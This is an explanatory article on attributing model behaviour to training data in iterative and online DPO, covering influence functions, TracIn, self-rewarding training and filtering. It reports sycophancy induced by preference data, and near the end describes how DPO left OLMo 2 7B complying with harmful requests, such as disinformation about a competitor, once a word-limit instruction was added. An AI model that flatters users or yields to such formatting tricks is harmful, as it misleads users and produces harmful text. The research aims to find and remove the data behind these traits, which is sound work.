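# Data attribution in iterative and online direct preference optimization

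## What is preference optimization, and what does data attribution assume about it?

Preference optimization is a stage of language model training, usually a late one, in which the model learns from comparisons where one response to a prompt was judged better than another. Data attribution tries to identify which training examples caused a trained model to behave as it does. It can be applied to preference optimization well enough when someone collects the comparisons once and trains on the stored file. In iterative and online preference optimization, training alternates with data collection, and the model being trained writes the responses it will learn from next. This loop violates an assumption of the standard attribution methods. To show where, this section covers the training loss, the usual definition of attribution, and the two formulas people use because the definition itself takes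 too much computation.

### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for winning and losing). The judge that chooses between the responses can be human annotators, a reward model (a network trained to score responses), or another language model. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a reward model to the pairs and then uses reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high-scoring responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which replaces both stages with a single classification-style loss.

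The derivation is short. Suppose every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and the judge prefers $y_w$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function. This is the Bradley-Terry model of comparisons. The reinforcement learning stage looks for the model $\pi$ that maximizes expected reward minus $\beta$ times a penalty for drifting away from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. That problem has an exact solution:

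$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. It is a sum over all possible responses, so estimating it is expensive. But solving for the reward gives $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z(x)$, and a comparison involves only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the $Z$ terms cancel. Put the model under training, $\pi_\theta$ with weights $\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$, take the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded preference, and the result is the DPO loss for one pair:

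$$\ell(\theta;x,y_w,y_l)=-\log\sigma(m_\theta),\qquad m_\theta=\beta\,\big(\rho_\theta(y_w)-\rho_\theta(y_l)\big)$$

where $\rho_\theta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the log ratio of the two models' probabilities for a response.

The full loss averages this over all pairs. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability the current model gives the whole response $y$. The reference model is a frozen copy, normally of the model before preference training, so each log ratio measures how much more or less likely training has made that response. The margin $m_\theta$ is the difference between the two log ratios, multiplied by $\beta$. When the current model starts as a copy of the reference, every pair's margin is initially zero and the loss is $\log 2\approx 0.69$.

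The strength parameter $\beta$ sets how far the model must move from the reference model to reach a given margin. For the margin to imply a 90% preference for the chosen response, $m_\theta$ must reach $\log 9\approx 2.2$. With $\beta=0.5$, the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one must grow 81-fold relative to the reference model. With $\beta=0.1$, they must grow by a factor of $9^{10}$, about 3.5 billion. These odds are for entire responses, possibly hundreds of words long, so the change per word can still be modest. The smaller value is an ordinary choice. For example, the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) uses $\beta=0.1$ for one pass of DPO over more than 100,000 pairs.

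The gradient for one pair follows from the chain rule. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(m)$ with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference model does not depend on $\theta$, so only the two $\pi_\theta$ terms contribute:

$$\nabla_\theta \ell=-\beta\,\sigma(-m_\theta)\,\big(g_w-g_l\big),\qquad g_w=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x),\quad g_l=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$$

Training steps go against the gradient, so each step combines a push to raise the probability of the chosen response with a push to lower that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-m_\theta)$ scales both pushes. It is one half at a zero margin, close to one when the model ranks the pair badly wrong, and close to zero when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate. A small step on one pair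 guarantees only that its margin grows. Because the model uses the same weights for both responses, the probability of the chosen response can also fall if their gradients overlap enough, as long as that of the rejected one falls further.

The weight matters for attribution because it depends on the current model. The same pair can change the model a lot at one point in training and hardly at all at another. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found the same dependence across models in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, where a pair that helps one model can harm another.

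### Removing one example

The usual definition of attribution is a counterfactual. Take a training set $D$ of $n$ examples, train on all of it, and get weights $\theta_D$. Take out one example $z$, train again, and get $\theta_{D\setminus z}$. Choose some measure of behaviour $f$. For flattery, $f$ could be the model's average loss on a set of flattering replies, so that a lower $f$ means a more flattering model. The leave-one-out influence of $z$ is

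$$\text{LOO}(z)=f(\theta_{D\setminus z})-f(\theta_D)$$

A positive value means that $f$ rises without $z$, in other words that $z$ had been making the model more flattering.

*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) traces leave-one-out retraining back to regression diagnostics and notes that scoring every example takes $n+1$ training runs. For the Index pairs, that would mean more than 100,000 runs of DPO. This count assumes that training is deterministic. In practice, the data order is random and the initialization often is too, so two runs on identical data differ, and that difference can easily hide the effect of removing one example. Averaging over repeated runs reduces the error, but halving it takes about four times as many runs.

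Hence the shortcuts. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the older of the two from robust statistics into machine learning. Let $\hat\theta$ minimize the average training loss, and give $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$. At the new minimum the total gradient is still zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to $\epsilon$ gives $H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon}+\nabla\ell(\hat\theta,z)=0$, where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Removing $z$ amounts to $\epsilon=-1/n$, so

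$$\text{LOO}(z)\approx\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(\hat\theta,z)$$

The factors in the product are, in order, the gradient of the behaviour, the inverse Hessian and the gradient of the example. The inverse Hessian corrects for how sharply the loss on the rest of the data rises as the weights move away from $\hat\theta$. The approximation is valid when $\hat\theta$ is the minimum of a smooth, strictly convex training loss and one example is a small part of the training data.

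On a logistic regression for handwritten digits, where those conditions hold, Koh and Liang found that predicted and actual changes matched closely. Language models meet neither condition, so the Hessian may have negative eigenvalues. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) describes the common fix, which is to replace the Hessian with the related Gauss-Newton Hessian plus a damping term, a sum that is always invertible. Hammoudeh and Lowd report work by Bae and colleagues showing that, on deep networks, the resulting estimate resembles the effect of fine-tuning near the final weights more than that of retraining from the start. One pass of DPO at a small learning rate probably leaves the weights some way from any minimum, so influence estimates for DPO may also be a poor guide to the effect of retraining.

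The other shortcut avoids the question of minima by following training as it happened. TracIn, from Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, credits an example with the change in $f$ at each step that used it. If step $t$ uses a batch $B_t$ of $b$ examples and learning rate $\eta_t$, the weights move by $-\frac{\eta_t}{b}\sum_{z\in B_t}\nabla\ell(\theta_t,z)$. To first order, the share of the drop in $f$ that belongs to $z$ is a product of two gradients, and the score is the sum:

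$$\text{TracIn}(z)=\sum_{t:\,z\in B_t}\frac{\eta_t}{b}\,\nabla f(\theta_t)\cdot\nabla\ell(\theta_t,z)$$

This describes the run well as long as each step is small enough for the first-order approximation to hold and the optimizer is plain gradient descent. Other optimizers need an adjusted formula. On a small digit classifier, Garima and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.978 between the first-order estimate and the actual change in loss per step. In practice, people store only a few checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) and sum over those, which loses some accuracy.

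TracIn divides up the change in $f$ over one training run, while leave-one-out influence compares two runs, so TracIn does not estimate leave-one-out influence even on ordinary data. Garima and colleagues consider this an advantage because deleting one of several near-copies of an example changes almost nothing, even though the copies together may have mattered a great deal. Their argument is reasonable, and it also means that the two methods can disagree without either being wrong. The benchmark *DATE-LM* (2025) compared attribution methods on several language-model tasks and found that none was best on all of them, and that simple baselines without attribution were sometimes enough.

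### The frozen-dataset assumption

All of these methods share a premise that *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) identifies as the common structure behind influence functions, TracIn and Data Shapley (a method that averages an example's contribution over many subsets of the data). For preference data, the premise is that removing or reweighting one pair does not change the prompt, the two responses or the label of any other pair in training.

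Leave-one-out trains on $D\setminus z$, the original dataset with $z$ removed. This shows what would have happened if $z$ had never been there only if the other $n-1$ examples would still have existed, word for word, an assumption the notation leaves implicit.

In the influence function it enters at the differentiation. The condition at the minimum contains the gradients of all the other examples, and the derivation lets those change only through $\theta$. Suppose instead that the extra weight on $z$ also alters what the other examples contain, and let $s$ be the rate at which their average gradient at $\hat\theta$ shifts as a result. The same calculation then gives

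$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}\big(\nabla\ell(\hat\theta,z)+s\big)$$

The textbook formula is the case $s=0$. A more accurate inverse Hessian does nothing about a missing $s$.

TracIn builds in this premise by summing over only the steps whose batch contained $z$. If $z$ helped to produce a later example $z'$, the whole effect of $z'$ on the model counts toward the score of $z'$, and none of it toward the score of $z$. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Snapshot of Influence* that, in online reinforcement learning, TracIn follows the order of training, unlike the influence function, but still leaves out the dependence of the data on the model.

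### Where iterative training breaks it

Ordinary DPO satisfies the premise because every pair exists before the first gradient step, so nothing the model learns from one pair can change the text of another. In the pipeline that Rafailov and colleagues outline, someone samples two responses per prompt from the reference model and has people label them before training starts. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) notes that DPO works directly on stored pairs and that many open datasets are available, so many projects don't generate responses at all.

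A preference dataset can be frozen with respect to a DPO run even when models wrote and ranked its responses. For writing tasks, the Index developers sampled responses from models, scored them with their own reward model and assembled the pairs from the scores before the DPO run began.

The qualification "with respect to" matters because the premise can hold for every preference pair in a pipeline and fail for the data used one stage earlier. Before DPO, a model normally goes through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. The fine-tuned model often writes the responses for the preference pairs. In that case, removing an example from the fine-tuning data would change the pairs.

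Iterative DPO breaks the assumption that the preference pairs themselves are fixed, because after each round of training the updated model generates the responses for the next round. The loss and gradient are the same, but a pair from the first round now affects the weights, the weights affect the second-round responses, and those responses become training pairs. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) names the two routes of influence in online reinforcement learning, where the same loop occurs. An example's optimization effect is its influence through later weight updates on given data, and its sampling effect is its influence through changes in the data that the model goes on to generate. On a frozen dataset there is no sampling effect. When there is one, "remove this example" becomes ambiguous, because one can either replay the recorded later data or let the altered model collect new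 data, and Rege shows that the answers can differ.

The missing term can't be added just by taking another derivative through the pipeline because, as Hu and colleagues point out, sampling a response is random and non-differentiable. They warn that the error from leaving the term out may compound exponentially over rounds, but its size has to be measured in experiments.

### Why anyone wants to know

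Much of the interest comes from alignment, where people want to know which data gave a model an unwanted trait. The standard example is sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them regardless of the facts, and preference data is an obvious possible source. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarizes the evidence. Sharma and colleagues found that people tend to prefer responses that match the user's views. Shapira and colleagues worked out that training amplifies such a bias roughly when, among the responses the starting model tends to write, those that endorse the user's view earn higher reward on average.

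The bias is uneven, however. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three preference datasets with a grader that accounts for whether the user's claim was valid. Chosen responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest gaps often occurred where agreement was the right answer. If these findings hold, the pressure towards flattery comes from particular pairs in particular contexts, which can't be identified from a dataset-wide average.

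On a frozen dataset, scores for individual examples can help find biased preference labels. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) tests this by ranking labels by influence. A sycophancy-biased label ranked as more suspect than a clean one about 71% of the time, compared with 80% for labels biased towards long responses and 50% by chance. This is better than the simple baselines in the same test, but the ranking still doesn't cleanly separate biased labels from clean ones.

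Iterative training adds a different difficulty, because by the third round the pair with the highest score for flattery may well be one that the model wrote itself. Finding out whether a human label from before the first round led the model to write that pair requires estimating the sampling effect, which the frozen-dataset formulas set to zero.

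## Which parts of the data does the model produce in each round?

Each round of DPO uses prompts, responses, labels, a reference model and starting weights. In iterative and online DPO, the model being trained writes the responses. Pipelines differ in how many of the other inputs also depend on that model, and each one that does gives an early training example another way to influence the final model.

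### One round of iterative DPO

The name "iterative DPO" comes from Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*. They took a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning and ran ordinary DPO on 10,000 prompts with human preference labels. The resulting model then supplied the responses for a second round:

1. Take 20,000 further instructions that have no responses yet.
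2. Sample four responses to each from the latest model.
3. Score every response with a reward model that stays fixed throughout.
4. Make the highest-scoring response the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one, and discard the other two.
5. Train with the DPO loss on the new pairs together with the original human-labelled ones.

With a language model as the judge, the win rate against an older OpenAI model rose from 50.2% after the first round to 53.6% after the second. Some of this modest gain may come from having three times as many prompts.

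For the second round, Xu and colleagues discarded the first round's weights and started again from the fine-tuned model. In this restarted training, the only output carried over from the first round is the set of pairs its model generated. A human-labelled pair can affect the final model directly, because it is in the training data again, and indirectly, because it helped train the model that generated the new pairs.

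In continual training, each round starts from the previous round's weights, and a sixth step usually makes the latest model the new reference. *SAEExplainer* (2026), for example, trains a model in two rounds to describe internal features of language models. After the first round, the updated model generates the new pairs and becomes the reference.

Resetting the reference has a consequence that is easy to miss. Every margin goes back to zero, so the penalty for drifting no longer counts the distance that earlier rounds covered. Suppose each round reached the exact solution given in the last section, with the same reward $r$ and the same $\beta$. Multiplying the solutions together gives, after $T$ rounds,

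$$\pi_T(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,T r(x,y)/\beta}$$

which is what a single round would give with $\beta/T$ in place of $\beta$. Three rounds at $\beta=0.1$ would act like one round at about 0.033. Real runs stop well short of the exact solution, so this shows the direction of the effect and not its size. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes a compromise, in which the next reference is a weighted merge of the current model and earlier ones.

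The selection in step 4 favours rare behaviour that the judge prefers. For example, a model might flatter the user in 5% of its responses, and the judge might always prefer flattery. With two independent samples per prompt, about 10% of prompts get at least one flattering response, and a flattering response is chosen for each of those prompts. With four samples it is 19% of prompts, and with twelve it is 46%. While flattery is rare, each percentage point increase in how often the model flatters raises the share of pairs that reward flattery by about $N$ points, where $N$ is the number of samples per prompt. So a small change to the model can produce a noticeably different dataset, even when the prompts and the judge stay the same.

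Training on the model's own responses can work better than training on stored ones. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AIPO*, tested this in a fairly clean comparison. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and used the same small reward model, PairRM, to rank the responses in both cases. Using the model's own responses instead of other models' stored responses raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 instructions, from 16.4% to 25.2%. After a correction for response length, the gain was smaller, from 20.8% to 23.7%. When the model also wrote new prompts, the corrected win rate rose to 26.0%. Their full iterative pipeline therefore has the current model write both prompts and responses in each round, and uses PairRM only to rank the responses.

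### Closing the loop every batch

Shen and colleagues also varied the number of rounds while keeping the total number of pairs constant. More rounds with fewer pairs each gave a higher peak and steadier training, but the benefit levelled off, and they settled on 20,000 pairs per round. Online DPO goes further by making every batch its own round.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe the basic version in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*. At each step, the current model writes two responses to each prompt in the batch. A larger, fixed language model compares them in both orders to cancel any preference for whichever comes first. The current model is updated once using the DPO loss on the resulting pairs, then responds to the next batch of prompts. The prompts come from an existing dataset, and the reference model remains the original fine-tuned model instead of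 being reset as in the iterative recipe.

The gradient in this procedure leaves something out. The weights $\theta$ now enter twice, in the loss and in the choice of responses. Sampling can't be differentiated, as noted earlier, but the average loss over all the responses the model might write can:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta;y_1,y_2)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\ell\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\;\nabla_\theta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)\big)\big]$$

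Here $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two samples, and the fixed annotator labels one of them as chosen. Guo and colleagues keep the first term and drop the second, so each update treats its batch as constant. The next batch still depends on the update, but the training gradients omit that dependence.

Human raters preferred online DPO to offline DPO 64% to 8% on summaries, with the rest ties, and 59% to 20% on prompts testing helpfulness. But the offline model was trained on stored human labels and the online model on AI labels, so the two differ in the source of the labels as well as the freshness of the responses.

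Two recent model reports, *Ministral 3* (2026) and *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026), describe a variant with soft labels. Their reward model gives a probability $p$ that one response is better, and the loss weights both possible orderings by that probability. In its simplest form this is

$$-p\log\sigma(m_\theta)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-m_\theta)$$

and its derivative with respect to the margin is $\sigma(m_\theta)-p$. At a zero margin, a pair with $p=0.55$ pushes a tenth as hard as a pair with a hard label. The Ministral developers also count any response that falls into an endless loop as the loser automatically, so part of their judge is a hand-written rule.

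### Self-rewarding training

The judge in all of these pipelines is a separate model. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had the model being trained judge its own responses. They reasoned that a frozen reward model limits what training can achieve, while a model that acts as its own judge might get better at judging as it trains.

Yuan and colleagues used Llama 2 70B as their base model and took their seed data from Open Assistant, a public collection of human-written conversations. The seed data consisted of 3,200 instructions with good human answers and 1,630 examples of judging, each with an instruction, a response, a short evaluation and a score. Open Assistant contains human rankings of responses but no such evaluations, so they used a model fine-tuned on the 3,200 answers to write them, and kept those whose scores agreed with the human rankings. The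 frozen-dataset assumption therefore already fails within the seed data, because removing one of the 3,200 answers would have slightly changed the model that wrote the evaluations.

The judging prompt has the model give a response up to five points, one each for being relevant, covering a substantial part of the question, usefully answering its basic elements, being clear and well organized in the manner of an AI assistant, and being of expert quality. The model writes a justification of up to 100 words and then the total. With this additive prompt, the model fine-tuned only on the instruction data agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs, compared with 26.6% with a different five-point prompt that described five alternative grades.

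Supervised fine-tuning on both kinds of seed data produced the model $M_1$. A fixed chat model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote new prompts based on a few examples taken mostly from the seed data. $M_1$ then wrote four responses to each prompt and scored each response three times. The responses with the highest and lowest average scores formed a pair, unless all the scores tied. DPO on the resulting 3,964 pairs turned $M_1$ into $M_2$. The same procedure with $M_2$ yielded 6,942 pairs and the final model, $M_3$. The paper counts supervised fine-tuning as the first of its three iterations, so there were only two rounds of DPO.

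| Model | What its last training step added | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3,200 instruction examples | not reported | 65.1% |
| $M_1$ | the same plus 1,630 judging examples | 9.94% | 78.7% |
| $M_2$ | 3,964 pairs from $M_1$ | 15.38% | 80.4% |
| $M_3$ | 6,942 pairs from $M_2$ | 20.44% | 81.7% |

The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, doubled over the two rounds, and the researchers' own small blind comparison also showed improvement. The responses also became much longer, which may account for some of the gain. The evidence that the model became a better judge is weaker. Its agreement with human rankings rose by 13.6 points when the seed judging examples were added, but by only 3 points over both rounds of self-generated data. The responses that $M_3$ scored as perfect were also the humans' favourite slightly less often than those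 that $M_2$ scored as perfect. Most of the judge's skill therefore came from the human rankings behind the seed data.

Yuan and colleagues also ran the loop without the judging examples. The model then often failed to give a score in the right format, and the scores it did give correctly tended to be 4. With so many ties, the same number of prompts gave only 541 pairs in the first round and 429 in the second. So the judge determines both the number of pairs and their content. Removing one example, as in the leave-one-out definition, would therefore change $n$ by an unknown amount instead of by one.

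Even here, the prompts came from outside the training loop, and an external model, Claude 2, compared saved checkpoints during DPO to decide when to stop. In a small trial, the trained models could also write usable new prompts, though the later models sometimes went on to answer them.

### Judging one step at a time

Self-rewarding training did little to improve performance in mathematics. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, suspected that a single score for a long solution was too crude, so they had the model judge individual steps instead. At each step, the model writes six candidates and compares them in pairs. The candidate with the most wins becomes the chosen response, and the one with the fewest becomes the rejected response. The winner is also added to the solution, and the next six candidates continue from it. If all candidates tie,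 the procedure goes back one step.

Each pair's prompt consists of a fixed question and all the earlier steps, which the model wrote and selected. Pairs from the same solution also depend on one another, because a different verdict at step two would change the text at step three even before any weights change.

The seed data again came partly from other models. OpenAI's o1 divided 28,889 existing solutions into steps and helped write the roughly 4,200 judging examples. The three DPO rounds used 400, 800 and 1,200 questions from a fixed dataset. Across the rounds, the 72-billion-parameter model's average over six mathematics tests rose from 55.9% to 60.6%. About four fifths of that rise comes from eight more correct answers on two small competition tests, so the average probably overstates the improvement. The accuracy of the model's step judgments began and ended at 95.6%.

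### What depends on the model

The table below marks an ingredient as "model" if earlier preference training can change it. The reference model entries for Xu and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues follow the usual convention that the reference is a copy of the starting weights.

| Pipeline | Prompts | Responses | Labels | Reference model | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
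| One-shot DPO on stored pairs | fixed | fixed | fixed | fixed | fixed |
| Iterative DPO with restarts, Xu and colleagues | fixed | model | fixed judge | fixed | fixed |
| Continual iterative DPO, Shen and colleagues | model | model | fixed judge | model | model |
| Online DPO with AI feedback, Guo and colleagues | fixed | model | fixed judge | fixed | model |
| Self-rewarding training, Yuan and colleagues | fixed | model | model | model | model |
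| Process-based self-rewarding, Zhang and colleagues | fixed question, earlier steps from the model | model | model | model | model |

A "fixed judge" applies the same standard in every round, but its judgments still change when the responses do. An early example can have a sampling effect when the model supplies prompts, responses or labels. It can also have an optimization effect that carries over between rounds if the reference or the starting weights come from the previous round. Restarted iterative DPO prevents this carryover because it discards the first round's weights.

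### How common is this in practice?

Training once on a stored set is still common. The preference data in *Olmo 3* (2025) include pairs with a chosen response from a large Qwen3 model and a rejected response from a tiny one. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026), which describes a Hebrew and English model, takes an existing collection of close to 300,000 pairs, translates half of it and adds a few thousand synthetic pairs. The Index model from the last section was also trained once on a stored set.

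Some stored sets also contain responses from the model that will be trained on them, usually as the rejected response. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) always takes the rejected response from the developers' own models. *Thomson* (2026) may use the model's own response as the rejected one if it ranks third or lower in a pool of candidates. As the last section noted, such pairs depend on the fine-tuning data. If a fine-tuning example gave the model a bad habit, it may also be why the set contains pairs that discourage the habit, so removing the example could remove both the habit and those pairs.

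Other developers collect new preference data for each round. In an influential early example, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training, each with new human comparisons. DPO used mainly the latest batches, but the reward model learned from all of them, so an old comparison could still influence later rounds through the reward model's choices. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a similar cycle for chat models in production. At each iteration, the developers add a new batch of preference data and retrain a separate reward model on the enlarged set. Earlier reward models were only 50 to 55% accurate on later batches of interactive chats, little better than chance, so the retraining made a real difference to the labels.

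Online DPO is also used to train released models. *Ministral 3* uses it for both its instruction-following and reasoning versions, and reports that it worked significantly better than DPO on stored pairs. The model in *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* was also trained partly with online DPO. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, gives the most detailed account. The smaller model went through 948 batches of online DPO, with twelve responses to each prompt and a fixed Qwen model as the judge. It generated about 2.9 million responses, of which fewer than half a million entered the loss. In a side experiment from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, online DPO raised the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 80.2 to 86.1, while DPO on stored pairs scored 80.0. The stored pairs came from other models and a different judge, so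 fresh responses may not explain the whole difference.

Of these nine reports from July 2025 onwards, counting Index, four refresh the preference data during training and five use a stored set. The sample is incomplete and covers only developers who publish their methods, but it shows that the problem is an ordinary one. None of the nine describes letting the model label its own preference pairs, so self-rewarding training for now looks more like a research method than a standard one. The Thomson developers excluded models related to the judge from the pool used to generate responses, to avoid bias towards them. Shen and colleagues found that language models made worse judges than PairRM.

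A pipeline can also use both stored and fresh data. When the Apertus developers applied online DPO directly to their 70-billion-parameter model, its answers became short and brittle. They therefore ran DPO first on a stored set with responses from 24 other models, and then ran online DPO. The frozen-dataset assumption holds for the preference pairs used to train the checkpoint between the two stages, but it fails for the released model, because online training started from that checkpoint and the model then generated eight responses to each of about 243,000 prompts.

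## How well can behaviour be attributed within one round?

In each round of iterative DPO, the preference pairs are fixed before training starts, as in ordinary DPO. The frozen-dataset assumption therefore holds from one checkpoint to the next, even where it fails for the run as a whole. Hu and colleagues built an attribution method for online reinforcement learning on this observation. It attributes the change in the weights over one round to the examples collected for that round, rather than attributing the final model to all its training data.

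### Scoring the examples of one round

Hu and colleagues designed the method for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. In each round of PPO, the current model acts, a buffer stores what it did, and the model trains on the buffer. The method scores each record in the buffer, which consists of a situation, an action, a reward and a few computed quantities. The most important of these quantities is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action was than the model's average in that situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is one complete response.

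Computing a score also requires a target, the measure of behaviour called $f$ earlier. Hu and colleagues define two. One is the log-probability of a particular action in a particular situation, such as slowing down behind another car. The other represents general performance. Expected reward is too noisy to use directly, so they average log-probability times advantage over actions sampled from the model at the start of the round. The score is the TracIn sum over that round's training steps.

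The same restriction works for DPO. Putting the DPO gradient into the TracIn formula gives, for a pair $z$ in round $k$,

$$I_k(z)=\beta\sum_{t:\,z\in B_t}\frac{\eta_t}{b}\,\sigma(-m_t)\;h_t\cdot(g_w-g_l),\qquad h_t=-\nabla f(\theta_t)$$

where the sum covers only the steps of round $k$ and $m_t$ is the pair's margin at step $t$. If $f$ is the loss on a set of flattering replies, $h_t$ is the direction in which those replies become more likely. A pair gets a high score when raising its chosen response above its rejected one moves the weights in that direction.

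To save computation, Hu and colleagues evaluate the gradients only once, at the round's starting weights. In DPO with a freshly reset reference, every pair's gradient would then be scaled by the same factor of one half, and the scores would not reflect the weighting that develops as the model learns some pairs faster than others.

Their performance target uses the buffer as its own yardstick, which is convenient but has consequences. Let $u_i$ be the advantage of record $i$ times the gradient of its log-probability. At the starting weights, and ignoring two auxiliary terms in the PPO loss, record $i$ pushes the weights along $u_i$, and the gradient of the target is the average $\bar u$ over all $n$ records. The score is therefore

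$$u_i\cdot\bar u=\frac1n\|u_i\|^2+\frac1n\sum_{j\neq i}u_i\cdot u_j$$

A record scores well if it agrees with the rest of the buffer. Hu and colleagues argue that the average over the buffer is reliable even when individual records are noisy, which is plausible if the errors are random. But if the reward model consistently favoured flattery, the average would favour it too, and the filter would remove the records that discourage it.

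The first term on the right is always positive, so a record with a large gradient raises its own score. *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (2026) describes this as a self-protection effect in a related scoring method. In its DPO experiments, a version that scores each pair only against the others was robust to corrupted preference labels.

In a small grid world, many of the lowest-scoring records had badly wrong advantage estimates, often with the wrong sign. Hu and colleagues then removed the negative-scoring records from one round and retrained from that round's starting weights. They repeated this test independently for other rounds, and performance improved consistently.

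With the filter applied in every round (iterative influence-based filtering), training needed 20 to 67% fewer rounds to match standard training across six control and navigation tasks. Dropping a similar number of records at random did worse than no filtering. When the task was to make a 2.7-billion-parameter language model less toxic, the filter discarded about half of each round's records, and training reached the standard result in less than half the rounds. Total runtime fell by a factor of about four. In the control tasks, removing every record with a negative score was often worse than removing only some of them, probably because the effects of individual records don't add up.

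Scoring responses against external data avoids the circularity. Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, score each response by its agreement with the gradient of an imitation loss on human-preferred solutions to reasoning problems. Their method, I-PPO, discards responses with negative scores and weights the others in proportion to their scores. On five models and three of their datasets, it raised exact-match accuracy over ordinary PPO by 3 to 13 percentage points in every case. However, each update uses the human-preferred solutions, so part of the gain may come from that extra supervision rather than from better attribution.

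### Tracing a harmful behaviour through DPO

A drop in training time shows that the scores are useful, but not that they can find the cause of a particular trait. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, provides better evidence on that point. It studies OLMo 2 7B, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after DPO. The model's DPO stage used a stored set of 378,000 pairs, so it corresponds to a single round.

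The behaviour arose by accident. Before DPO, the model refused harmful requests. After DPO, it still refused the plain versions but often complied if the request included a formatting instruction. The DPO-trained model complied in 0% of 100 attempts when asked for a message spreading false information about a competitor, but in 95% when "(no more than 50 words)" was added.

The attribution method compares activations, the internal values a network computes while processing text, and needs no gradients:

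1. Find prompts that show the behaviour. From 8,000 generated requests, 150 met strict criteria: the later checkpoint produced harmful text only when the formatting instruction was present, and the earlier one never did.
2. For each prompt, feed both checkpoints' responses through the earlier checkpoint, average the activations over each response, and subtract the earlier checkpoint's response from the later one's. The mean of the 150 differences is the probe.
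3. For each training pair, subtract the rejected response's average activation from the chosen one's in the same way.
4. Rank the pairs by the cosine similarity between their difference and the probe.

As a check, Xiao and Aranguri added the probe to the earlier checkpoint's activations. The model then complied with harmful requests more often, but only when the formatting instruction was present.

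Similarity alone does not show that a pair caused the behaviour, so they edited the data and repeated the DPO training. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8% of the data, cut the rate of harmful responses by 63% on 120 real user prompts. Performance on mathematics and instruction-following tests did not drop noticeably, though the model refused harmless requests slightly more often. Keeping the same pairs but swapping their chosen and rejected labels cut the rate by 78%, with a small loss in mathematics.

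The probe was compared with two other rankings. One used a language model to rate how much more toxic the chosen response was than the rejected one. The other adapted LESS, a gradient-based influence method, to the DPO loss. The probe did best at 30,000 pairs, but both alternatives did better at the smallest size tested. The probe was also cheaper: 12 GPU-hours (about \$30) for the full dataset, compared with 128 GPU-hours (about \$320) for the gradients and \$500 for the language model. These figures exclude the cost of building the probe.

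Swapping labels may work better than deletion because deleting a pair only removes its effect on training, while swapping its labels reverses that effect. In many of the top-ranked pairs, the labels looked wrong because the chosen response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. At a zero margin, the reversed gradient is exactly the negative of the original, so to first order a swap should have twice the effect of a deletion. Twice 63% is more than 100%, so the first-order estimate must fail before that point.

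Other datasets also contain mislabelled pairs. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* used influence scores to flag 100 pairs in Anthropic's public helpfulness data, and human annotators judged 47 of them mislabelled.

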